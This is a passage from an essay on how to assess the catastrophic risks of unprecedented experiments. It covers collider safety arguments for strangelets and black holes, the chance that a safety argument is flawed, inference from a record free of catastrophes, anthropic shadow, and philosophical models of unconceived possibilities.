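| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | About 0.1 |
| CERN, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| CERN, slow destruction over up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
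| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent first gave the last of these bounds as 2 in 100,000, which allows roughly 100,000 expected deaths. He corrected it in 2015, but *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) uses the higher figures again. His criticism does not depend on which figures are right. The 2026 essay also gives his credences in various kinds of new physics.

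Even these bounds are less firm than they look. The Brookhaven figures assume that N × p equals 1 for the Moon, which would have given it a 37 per cent chance of surviving (e^(−1) ≈ 0.37), so its survival is not surprising. For 95 per cent confidence, N × p must be about 3, which triples each Brookhaven bound.

The physicists had also described their results badly. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion a year would allow about a 63 per cent chance that the collider destroyed the Earth in that time. After Kent complained, the Brookhaven panel removed its reassuring remarks and said that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but objects that the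 US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version, and that Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

Kent also asks what risk would be acceptable. British policy on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 (a million billion) a year. If future generations count as well, he suggests 1 in 10^22.

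Some physicists at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, which happens about once in 100 million years. They thought a much smaller artificial risk would be acceptable. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, and that people might be able to deflect an asteroid anyway. De Rújula dismissed the whole calculation, calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

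Multiplying is not absurd, and Kent is right that the bounds didn't justify the confidence people placed in them. A more serious objection is that he leaves out the benefits of the research. He partly accepts this, but replies that benefits could only show that a risk was worth taking, whereas the physicists had claimed it was negligible. His limit of 1 in 10^15 is harder to defend, because it may be impossible to show that any new experiment meets it.

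### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By the time CERN was building the LHC, attention had moved to black holes. The lawyer Eric Johnson describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) how the safety case kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might make one if there were extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report concluded that any black hole would evaporate. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether evaporation was certain, and CERN commissioned further work.

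Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. Their argument has three layers, and each is meant to hold if the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues summarise them:

1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate quickly.
2. If they did not evaporate, cosmic rays would be making stable ones too. Any that kept an electric charge would get stuck in the Earth, which is still here. The LHC could be dangerous only if black holes lost their charge but did not evaporate, and this combination looks very unlikely.
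3. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, some would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. Any that grew fast enough to be dangerous would already have destroyed many white dwarfs and neutron stars.

An uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. A black hole inside such a star would consume it in much less time than astronomers know these stars have existed.

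How fast a black hole would grow depends on the number of extra dimensions. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano estimated it could consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years with one extra dimension, but would take billions of years with five or more. The evidence from dead stars is therefore most important if there are few extra dimensions.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster and wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In a talk, Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 1 in 10^40, but this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The calculation assumes that the physicists have correctly worked out what a black hole would do to a white dwarf, so its result is very different from the chance that the LHC is dangerous.

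Other people at CERN described the result in stronger terms. A CERN safety group wrote that black holes posed "no conceivable danger", and another committee called this proof. CERN's chief scientist said officials were told to call the probability zero instead of very small. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety report, later described the reviews as a "foregone conclusion".

Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the physicists had decided on the answer first and then looked for reasons. It could also be honest progress, since theorists improved the argument each time someone found a flaw in it. The 2008 version is clearly better than the 1999 one. But the 1999 version was wrong about whether a collider could make a black hole at all, and the people who wrote it seemed no less sure than those who wrote the 2008 version.

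### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, a philosopher, and his colleagues turned this concern into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The argument may not be, so the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, or argument error, and P(X|not A) is the chance of a catastrophe if it is.

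Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very good, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

If an experiment has a reported risk of one in a billion, allowing for a possible mistake in the report could raise the risk to about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would barely change a larger reported risk, such as 10 per cent.

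Ord and his colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often arguments fail. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because journals don't retract every flawed paper. Physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers, but the CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

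Mistakes can enter in the theory, the model or the calculations, and Ord and his colleagues give an example of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Their example of a bad model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where experts got the yield badly wrong, although physicists now dispute the paper's explanation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. Johnson reports a similar mistake at the LHC, where a magnet unit broke apart in a 2007 test because the designers had got a simple balance of forces wrong and four engineering reviews had missed it.

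RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument from the Earth's survival ignored observer selection. After correcting the argument, they estimated the risk at less than 1 in 10^12 a year. The collider was apparently safe despite the flaw, which illustrates that P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe given that the safety argument is flawed, may be tiny.

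That number matters enormously, and nobody knows how to estimate it. In the example above, with a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, the result depends on it as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
| --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | About 1 in a million |
| One in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| One in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

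Ord and his colleagues think it would be bold to choose a very low probability of disaster for the LHC without a good argument. But even if a safety report contains a mistake, all five of Kent's conditions would still have to hold for the collider to produce a dangerous strangelet, and physicists had reasons to doubt several of them before anyone considered the evidence from the Moon. Someone who takes those reasons seriously could choose a probability of one in a million or less. Those reasons could also be wrong, and a mistake in basic theory might undermine both them and the safety report.

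The best remedy for the risk of a flawed safety argument is to have several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is why Ord and his colleagues praise the layers of argument in Giddings and Mangano's work. These layers aren't fully independent, however, because they all use some of the same physics.

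Ord and his colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, uncertainty can raise the risk far more than lower it, because the estimate has very little room to fall. They admit that their argument could be wrong, but even someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of being right would have to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The more difficult objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop one. Ord and his colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists have described ways they might destroy the world.

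This is a good answer for pencils, but it creates a problem for anyone worried about unforeseen hazards, because by definition nobody has described how these would cause harm. If risks cancel out whenever no mechanism is known, they should also cancel for a completely new kind of experiment. To avoid that conclusion, one needs a reason from outside the formula to think that doing the experiment is more dangerous than not doing it, for example that it creates conditions which have never existed before.

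### Could a court decide?

People have asked courts to stop experiments of this kind, and judges generally have the power to stop activities that endanger lives. In 1997 opponents asked a court in Hawaii to block the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. The court weighed the estimated costs and probabilities and refused.

Johnson argues that this approach doesn't work well for frontier experiments. The only people who understand the danger are usually involved in the experiment or know people who are. All five members of the CERN group that reviewed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division. The assessment may also depend on facts that the experiment is supposed to discover, such as the number of dimensions. And when the calculated risk is very low, the chance that the safety argument is wrong is much greater than that risk.

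He suggests that judges should instead look at the people and the argument in more general terms. They could ask whether the assessors' careers depended on the answer, whether their colleagues would have welcomed criticism, and how complicated the argument is. Bias has more chances to affect the result of a long chain of reasoning than that of simple arithmetic.

Johnson also wants judges to compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other things. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and was content to rely on experts. But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that "unknown unknowns" can make predictions worthless. Randall noticed the tension and wrote that she did not quite know how to resolve it.

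This would help a judge decide how far to trust an assessment, but it can't show whether an experiment is dangerous, because biased people are often right. Randall could also be consistent, since particle physics makes much better predictions than economics. Johnson's suspicion of complicated arguments conflicts with the advice of Ord and his colleagues, because the easiest way to guard against a mistake is to add another independent argument, which makes the case longer. A sensible judge would distinguish a chain of 30 steps, where one mistake ruins the argument, from three separate arguments that would all have to fail.

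Johnson does not claim that the LHC is dangerous. His proposal would be most useful before an experiment starts, when a court could order an independent review. It would be much less useful if judges had to choose between two groups of physicists based only on their character.

### Experiments with no natural counterpart

At first sight, cosmic rays seem to rule out even dangers that nobody has thought of. If their collisions have reproduced an experiment billions of times and the Moon is still there, it shouldn't matter whether anyone can name what might have gone wrong. This natural precedent argument would then be one of the few protections against unforeseen hazards.

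Cosmic-ray collisions are never exactly the same as those in an experiment, and physicists need to know what danger they are looking for to judge whether the differences matter. For strangelets, the speed of the collision products was crucial. For black holes, it was electric charge, so physicists had to look at white dwarfs and neutron stars instead of the Moon. They could make these corrections only because they had a fairly detailed idea of each danger. Cosmic rays still provide some reassurance about dangers that nobody has described, but nobody can say how much.

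Many experiments have no such precedent. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the coldest known natural place is about one degree above it. CFCs barely existed in nature before Midgley's team adopted them, so in 1928 there was no natural record to show whether they were safe in the stratosphere. Chemists could have tried to calculate the danger, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for the ignition of the atmosphere, but they would first have had to suspect that CFCs might affect ozone.

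## What a record without catastrophe can show

No discovery has yet destroyed a civilisation. This record is evidence about every danger at once, including those nobody has thought of, because people would have noticed a catastrophe whatever its cause. It gives some support to people who answer arguments about unforeseen hazards by saying that such a long run of good results can't be luck. But even on generous assumptions, the record supports much weaker conclusions about the future than most people expect.

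### A thousand safe discoveries

Suppose scientists have made n discoveries, each with the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, and all of them turned out safe. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would leave the record only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a clean record has about a 5% chance of occurring when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any higher value of p would make the clean record even less likely.

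After 1,000 safe discoveries, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent for each discovery. That sounds reassuring, but at that rate the chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 is

1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95 per cent

A longer record doesn't remove this problem. After a million safe discoveries, the upper bound on the risk falls to three in a million per discovery, but at that rate the next million would still have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. This is because the bound is the rate at which a million discoveries have only a one in twenty chance of all being safe.

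This is an upper bound, and the true risk could be a thousand times smaller or zero. To get an estimate, people need a prior, which is a distribution describing what they believed about p before they looked at the record. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance that n discoveries are all safe is

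∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance that n + m discoveries are all safe is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next m are safe, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next discovery is a disaster after n safe discoveries is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 safe discoveries, that is about 0.1 per cent. The chance that the next 1,000 are all safe is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one disaster among them is just under 50 per cent.

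A uniform prior is probably far too pessimistic. Someone who held it would have given the very first discovery an even chance of causing a catastrophe, and would have been 99 per cent sure that the risk per discovery was above one in a hundred. Nobody believes that about a new alloy or a new species of beetle. It would be more reasonable to spread one's belief evenly over powers of ten, so that a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as a risk between one in ten and certainty. The same clean record then gives a very different answer:

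| Belief before seeing 1,000 safe discoveries | Chance of disaster in the next 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 50% |
| Every power of ten is equally likely, from one in a trillion up to 1 | 3.4% |
| Even odds that p is exactly zero, otherwise uniform | 0.05% |

The record rules out high risks. If each discovery had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 1,000 discoveries all being safe would be about 1 in 23,000. But the record can't distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a billion, since 1,000 discoveries would almost always be safe at either level. A confident estimate in that range has to be based on something other than the record.

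### What to count

Both rules assume that future discoveries carry the same risk as past ones. People who worry about unprecedented conditions deny this. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 discoveries involved conditions that had never occurred in nature. Someone worried about such discoveries should perhaps count only those 20, which raises the upper bound on the risk from each one to about 14 per cent.

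Ignoring the other 980 completely would be too strict, because a novel experiment usually resembles older ones in most respects. If people always chose the narrowest category, every experiment would be in a category of its own, and no one could use past experiments to judge a new one. But there is no formula for how much the other 980 should count.

The choice of what to count as one trial is also arbitrary. Recombinant DNA could count as one discovery, fifty years of research, or the hundreds of millions of experiments that Berg mentioned. Counting experiments gives an upper bound of around one in a hundred million on the chance that each causes a catastrophe, while counting a single discovery gives almost no reassurance.

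The choice of unit makes little difference if the future contains as many units as the past, because a smaller unit carries less risk but there are more of them. The choice matters when the pace of research changes. Suppose scientists have worked safely for a century and will publish as many papers in the next decade as in that whole century. With a uniform prior, counting by years gives about a 9 per cent chance of disaster in the next decade, while counting by papers gives 50 per cent. Counting papers makes more sense if the danger comes from making discoveries, and counting years makes more sense if it comes from living with them.

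### The anthropic shadow

If a discovery had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Any civilisation that examines its past will therefore find no disaster that wiped it out, whether such disasters are rare or common.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this leads people to underestimate natural risks. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could survive to observe. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that people exist today, the chance that the catastrophe is in their past is

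PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. If there were 200 inhabited planets, eruptions would strike 100 of them, and people would survive on only 10 of those. Of the 110 planets still inhabited, 1 in 11 would have had an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

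The record of asteroid craters may show this selection effect. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would have survived to find the crater, so the lack of such a crater is not evidence that these asteroids are rare. Astronomers now learn more about this danger by looking for asteroids directly than by studying craters.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this reasoning leaves out an important piece of evidence, humanity's long survival. Survivors have probably had fewer eruptions than average for their planet, but a planet with frequent deadly eruptions is unlikely to have any survivors after a long time. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so people can use the observed frequency after all.

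For example, suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the true rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. As before, people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption.

- Humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the rate is 1 in 11.
- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and his colleagues noticed.
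- Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

The record contains one eruption, which people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving whichever rate is correct. That 10 per cent therefore doesn't affect the comparison between the rates, and a geologist who ignored the fact that eruptions can be fatal would also get 72 to 1.

Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. If Jill studied Earth's geology, she would estimate the rate of eruptions from how often they had occurred, just as she would estimate the bias of a coin from its tosses. Thomas sees no reason why a human who knows the same facts should reach a different answer. Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once its inhabitants know their history, he says, the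 colour of the sky gives them no further information about the risk.

Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence. Rose (2024) was largely persuaded by Thomas's paper and discussed it in a forum post, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A commenter on the post checked the argument against two well-known principles. One treats each person as a random member of everyone who actually exists, while the other gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people. The commenter started with even odds that the yearly risk of extinction was 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Under both principles, one safe year reduced the chance of the higher risk from 50 to 36 per cent, as it would in ordinary statistics.

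Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the principles can disagree slightly if there is a second planet. In his example, they give 38.5 and 35.7 per cent. He still doubts that there is a significant anthropic shadow. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another method, and finds that what people can infer about life around other stars from when they exist may depend on the prior they choose.

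Thomas seems right that people who have survived for a long time should become more confident that they are fairly safe. But the argument shows only that a record without catastrophes counts as evidence in the same way as any other run of zeros. If every catastrophe is fatal, survivors will always find none, and the rule of three still limits how much they can conclude.

### Why natural survival is a poor guide to technology

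Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence unaffected by observer selection. For some disasters, other planets provide it. If black holes or strange matter often destroyed planets, some of the Earth's neighbours would probably have disappeared, and people would still be here to notice. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

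For vacuum decay, they used the date when the Earth formed:

1. Astronomers estimate how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang.
2. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the chance that the region lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ).
3. If τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early, since few regions last long enough to form planets late.
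4. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if τ were short.

Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion. They put the risk from colliders at less than 1 in 10^12 a year, assuming that nature produces similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often.

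Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date is irrelevant to most disasters. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so a planet that forms late is no less likely to survive its first few billion years than an early one. Vacuum decay is different because it would also prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay and thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version. Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 would be only 10, making the limit on collider risk a hundred times weaker.

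If Thomas is right, this indirect method was unnecessary. He treats 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as ordinary evidence and gets a stronger bound of about 4.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence. This is the rule of three again, since 13.7 divided by 3 is about 4.6.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used a more direct record, the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly lower than that, and likely below 1 in 87,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

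They also tested whether observer selection could have misled them. If a chance event, such as the origin of language, makes people able to study their own past, the limit changes by less than a factor of two. The limit fails only if developing this ability always takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks their original figures needed no correction.

These limits cover natural dangers that nobody has identified, so they are unusually relevant to unforeseen hazards. An unknown natural process that often wiped out species like ours would probably have wiped us out already. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say there is "no similar guarantee" for risks our ancestors did not face, and Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude most disasters that require technology.

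By the rule of three, 200,000 years of human survival puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000. For a technology that has existed for only fifty years, the same rule gives a limit of about 1 in 17 a year. Almost nobody thinks a typical new technology is that dangerous, but their confidence has to come from knowledge of the technology, because fifty years of survival is too short a record to justify it, and a technology that doesn't exist yet has no record.

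### Estimating surprises from past surprises

People have had plenty of unpleasant surprises short of catastrophe, and these may help to predict new ones. One method is Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. Suppose an agency has recorded 20 unexpected accidents with new chemicals (the data are invented):

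| Cause of harm | Times seen |
| --- | --- |
| Poisonous impurity | 8 |
| Slow build-up in the body | 5 |
| Unexpected explosion | 3 |
| Dangerous reaction in sunlight | 1 |
| Interference with hormones | 1 |
| Damage to soil bacteria | 1 |
| Reaction with another household product | 1 |

The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations, which here is 4/20, or 20 per cent. If we removed one accident at random, its cause would be missing from the remaining 19 only if it was one of the four causes seen once. That would happen 20 per cent of the time, and the next accident should have a new cause about as often.

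This is a clever way to learn something about causes missing from a list without having to name them. But the 20 per cent applies only if there is another accident, and it doesn't indicate how bad that accident will be. The estimate also depends on how the agency sorts its cases. If officials counted interference with hormones as slow build-up, it would fall to 15 per cent.

The method is least useful for very large surprises, because there have been so few. Fission, CFCs and nuclear winter all did or threatened harm in different ways, so each would appear once in a table. The estimated chance that the next great surprise will be of a new kind would then be 3/3, or 100 per cent. That is easy to believe, but people want to know whether there will be another great surprise, and the method doesn't estimate that.

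*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two ways to allow for errors that scientists have not identified. Both start from the fact that measurements of the same quantity often disagree by more than their stated errors allow. One, from the astrophysicist William Press, assumes that each measurement is either sound or completely wrong, and estimates the probability that it is sound. The other, from Bernal and Peacock, assumes that every measurement may be somewhat biased and that its stated error may be too small.

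For example, physicists have tried in three different ways to measure how often colliding particles of light turn into matter, and the results disagree with one another. Combining them in the usual way gives a 90 per cent range of about 2 to 11 per cent below the rate that accepted theory predicts, which suggests that the theory is wrong. But Press's method gives a range from about a quarter of the predicted rate to nearly five times that rate, so there is no good reason to reject the theory.

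Hatfield also used past predictions for nuclear fusion. Physicists wanted to know how much laser energy it would take to make a fuel capsule release more energy than the laser puts in. He counted two earlier predictions as wrong and one as right, and took 10 megajoules, give or take 1, as an illustrative new estimate. The ordinary 90 per cent range was 9 to 12 megajoules. Press's method widened it to between 7 and 33, and Bernal and Peacock's to between 4 and 73.

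In December 2022 an existing laser achieved the goal with about 2 megajoules, below all three ranges. This isn't a fair test of the method, since Hatfield had made up the figure of 10 for the example. But he had also assumed that the energy needed could not be below 2 megajoules, because the same laser had failed until then, so even a method designed to allow for surprises depends on assumptions about how large they can be.

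Hatfield says that both methods are models and can fail, for instance if several measurements share a hidden error. The methods also help little with unforeseen hazards, because people must already know which quantity to measure.

### The missing denominator

To estimate a rate from past surprises, people also need to know how many discoveries caused no harm. The nuclear industry has figures of this kind. Hatfield cites research on reactors whose designers sometimes claimed a failure rate of one per million years of operation. The world's reactors have run for about 15,000 years in total, so at that rate the chance of even one such failure would be only 1.5 per cent. There has been more than one, which is good evidence that the claimed rate was too low.

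Nobody keeps a similar count for discoveries. Suppose historians find 30 discoveries that did serious unexpected harm. If scientists have made 10,000 comparable discoveries, the rate is three in a thousand, but if they have made ten million, it is three in a million. Historians also have more reason to write about the ozone hole than about a refrigerant that worked for forty years without side effects.

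*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) mentions the textbook example of survivorship bias, in which engineers study damage to aircraft but see only the planes that returned. The history of research often has the opposite bias, because disasters get most of the attention, and this makes research look more dangerous than it is.

Other gaps in the record make discovery look safer than it is. Laboratories may not report near misses, and doctors may never trace a small rise in a common disease to its cause. Some harms haven't had time to appear. A historian in 1970 would have listed CFCs among the safe discoveries. If harm usually takes thirty years to show, and half of 1,000 apparently safe discoveries are more recent than that, only 500 are old enough to count as evidence of safety. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the risk per discovery of 0.6 per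 cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

Uneven record-keeping matters less for catastrophes themselves, since nobody would have overlooked the death of a large share of humanity. It matters more when people use the frequency of smaller disasters to guess how often a much larger one might happen.

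## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has conceived

The obvious way to fix a possibly incomplete list of dangers is to add an entry for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all. Its clear advantage is that it lets a safety team learn from evidence that its list is incomplete. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, so if the team gives its listed explanations a total probability of exactly 1, no observation can persuade it that it has missed something.

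But the team needs to know how likely the catch-all is, and how likely any particular observation would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose engineers give their listed explanations of how a new machine behaves 99 per cent and the catch-all 1 per cent. They then see a reading that the listed explanations would produce only once in a thousand times. The new probability of the catch-all is

0.01q / (0.01q + 0.99 × 0.001)

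where q is the chance of that reading if something else is going on. If q is 0.5, the catch-all jumps to about 83 per cent. If q is 0.001, it stays at 1 per cent. Nobody can calculate q, because no prediction follows from "something else".

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all for "everything else" makes sense. To define it, people would have to subtract the possibilities they had listed from the full set, which they can't grasp. They do accept a more modest catch-all that covers only what a person suspects she has left out, much as a commuter allows for "some unusual road incident". But nobody has the kind of experience with an unprecedented experiment that a commuter has with road incidents.

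### Stanford's argument from history

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists regularly fail to think of important possibilities:

1. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals.
2. This works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals.
3. In the past they often hadn't. Later scientists accepted theories that their predecessors had never considered, although the evidence already available supported those theories about as well.
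4. So today's scientists have probably missed serious rivals to their own theories.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen. In his 2006 book, quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford describes human minds as "not well-suited to exhausting" the alternatives from which fundamental theories come. He notes in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009) that Sherri Roush independently reached a similar view, though they disagree about how far the problem extends.

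Safety reviewers reason in much the same way when they call an experiment safe after ruling out every danger they can think of. Midgley's team ruled out fire and poisoning before recommending CFCs. Reviewers can also miss a danger when their fundamental theories are right, since chlorine destroys ozone through ordinary chemistry. But Stanford's history doesn't show how often experts overlook a practical danger, and most of the possibilities they overlook are presumably harmless.

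In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén replies to Stanford that the chance that scientists have missed a rival theory depends on social and historical facts, such as how they organise their work and how long the current theory has been around. If thousands of people have had a century to find a better theory and nobody has, that is fair evidence that none exists. This is a good defence of old theories, but it is less reassuring about a new experiment, where perhaps a dozen people have looked for hazards for a few months.

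Those people may also be considering too narrow a range of ideas. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which stay close to familiar ideas, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones, and argues that scientific careers mostly reward the cold kind. He adds that a group of cautious people can still search widely if they start from different places. A panel that included an atmospheric chemist might have asked in 1928 where CFCs end up, although much of the relevant chemistry was still unknown.

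### When a fourth outcome appears

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, asked what should happen to the old probabilities when somebody discovers a new possibility. Suppose a company is about to test a new paint and lists three outcomes. A chemist then points out that sunlight might make the paint give off a poisonous gas, and the company gives this a 10 per cent chance. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the probabilities change as follows:

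| Outcome | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint works | 50% | 45% |
| Paint peels | 30% | 27% |
| Paint catches fire | 20% | 18% |
| Paint gives off gas | Not listed | 10% |

Each old probability falls by a tenth, so the ratios between them remain 5 to 3 to 2. In general, for any two of the old outcomes A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. The rule gets its name because it reverses ordinary updating. When people rule out an outcome, Bayes' rule shares its probability among the remaining outcomes in proportion. If chemists later proved that the paint could not give off gas, the company would return to 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

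Karni and Vierø also consider cases where people discover a new link between things they already knew about. Their example is from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about yellow fever and the bowls of water but did not suspect a connection. Many unforeseen hazards are probably like this. In Karni and Vierø's model, the link was already on the list of possibilities, with a probability of zero. Their rule, unlike Bayes' rule, lets that probability rise above zero.

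But the rule doesn't supply the 10 per cent, and the company can't use it until somebody has thought of the gas. The rule can also give the wrong ratios. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine a man whose partner says she is working late. He sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. The man now thinks an affair is less likely relative to innocent friendship, so he has changed the ratio between two old possibilities, but it would be odd to call him irrational.

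The same could happen with the paint. If the gas would come from a solvent that also burns easily, discovering this possibility should raise the probability we assign to fire relative to peeling, so the ratio of 2 to 3 should change.

A defender of the rule could say that the man first adds the party to his list, keeping the old ratios, and only then works out what the party implies about the affair. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since he receives no further evidence that would explain the second step. The defence may keep the rule formally intact, but the ratios can still end up different. The rule is a sensible default when a new outcome is unrelated to the old ones, but it works poorly when the outcome reveals something about how the whole system works.

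### People who expect surprises

People can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, added an outcome called "none of the above" to their earlier model. Their example compares an established medicine with a newly approved one for the same illness that appears more effective. Each may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has imagined, which makes nine combinations, and the patient can fully describe only four. In the model, the value of the unimagined effect depends on whether the patient is frightened or excited by the unknown. A fearful patient may choose the old medicine even though the new one seems to work better.

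A discovery can also leave people feeling more ignorant. Karni and Vierø note that mapping each new part of the Earth left less to explore, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought to ask.

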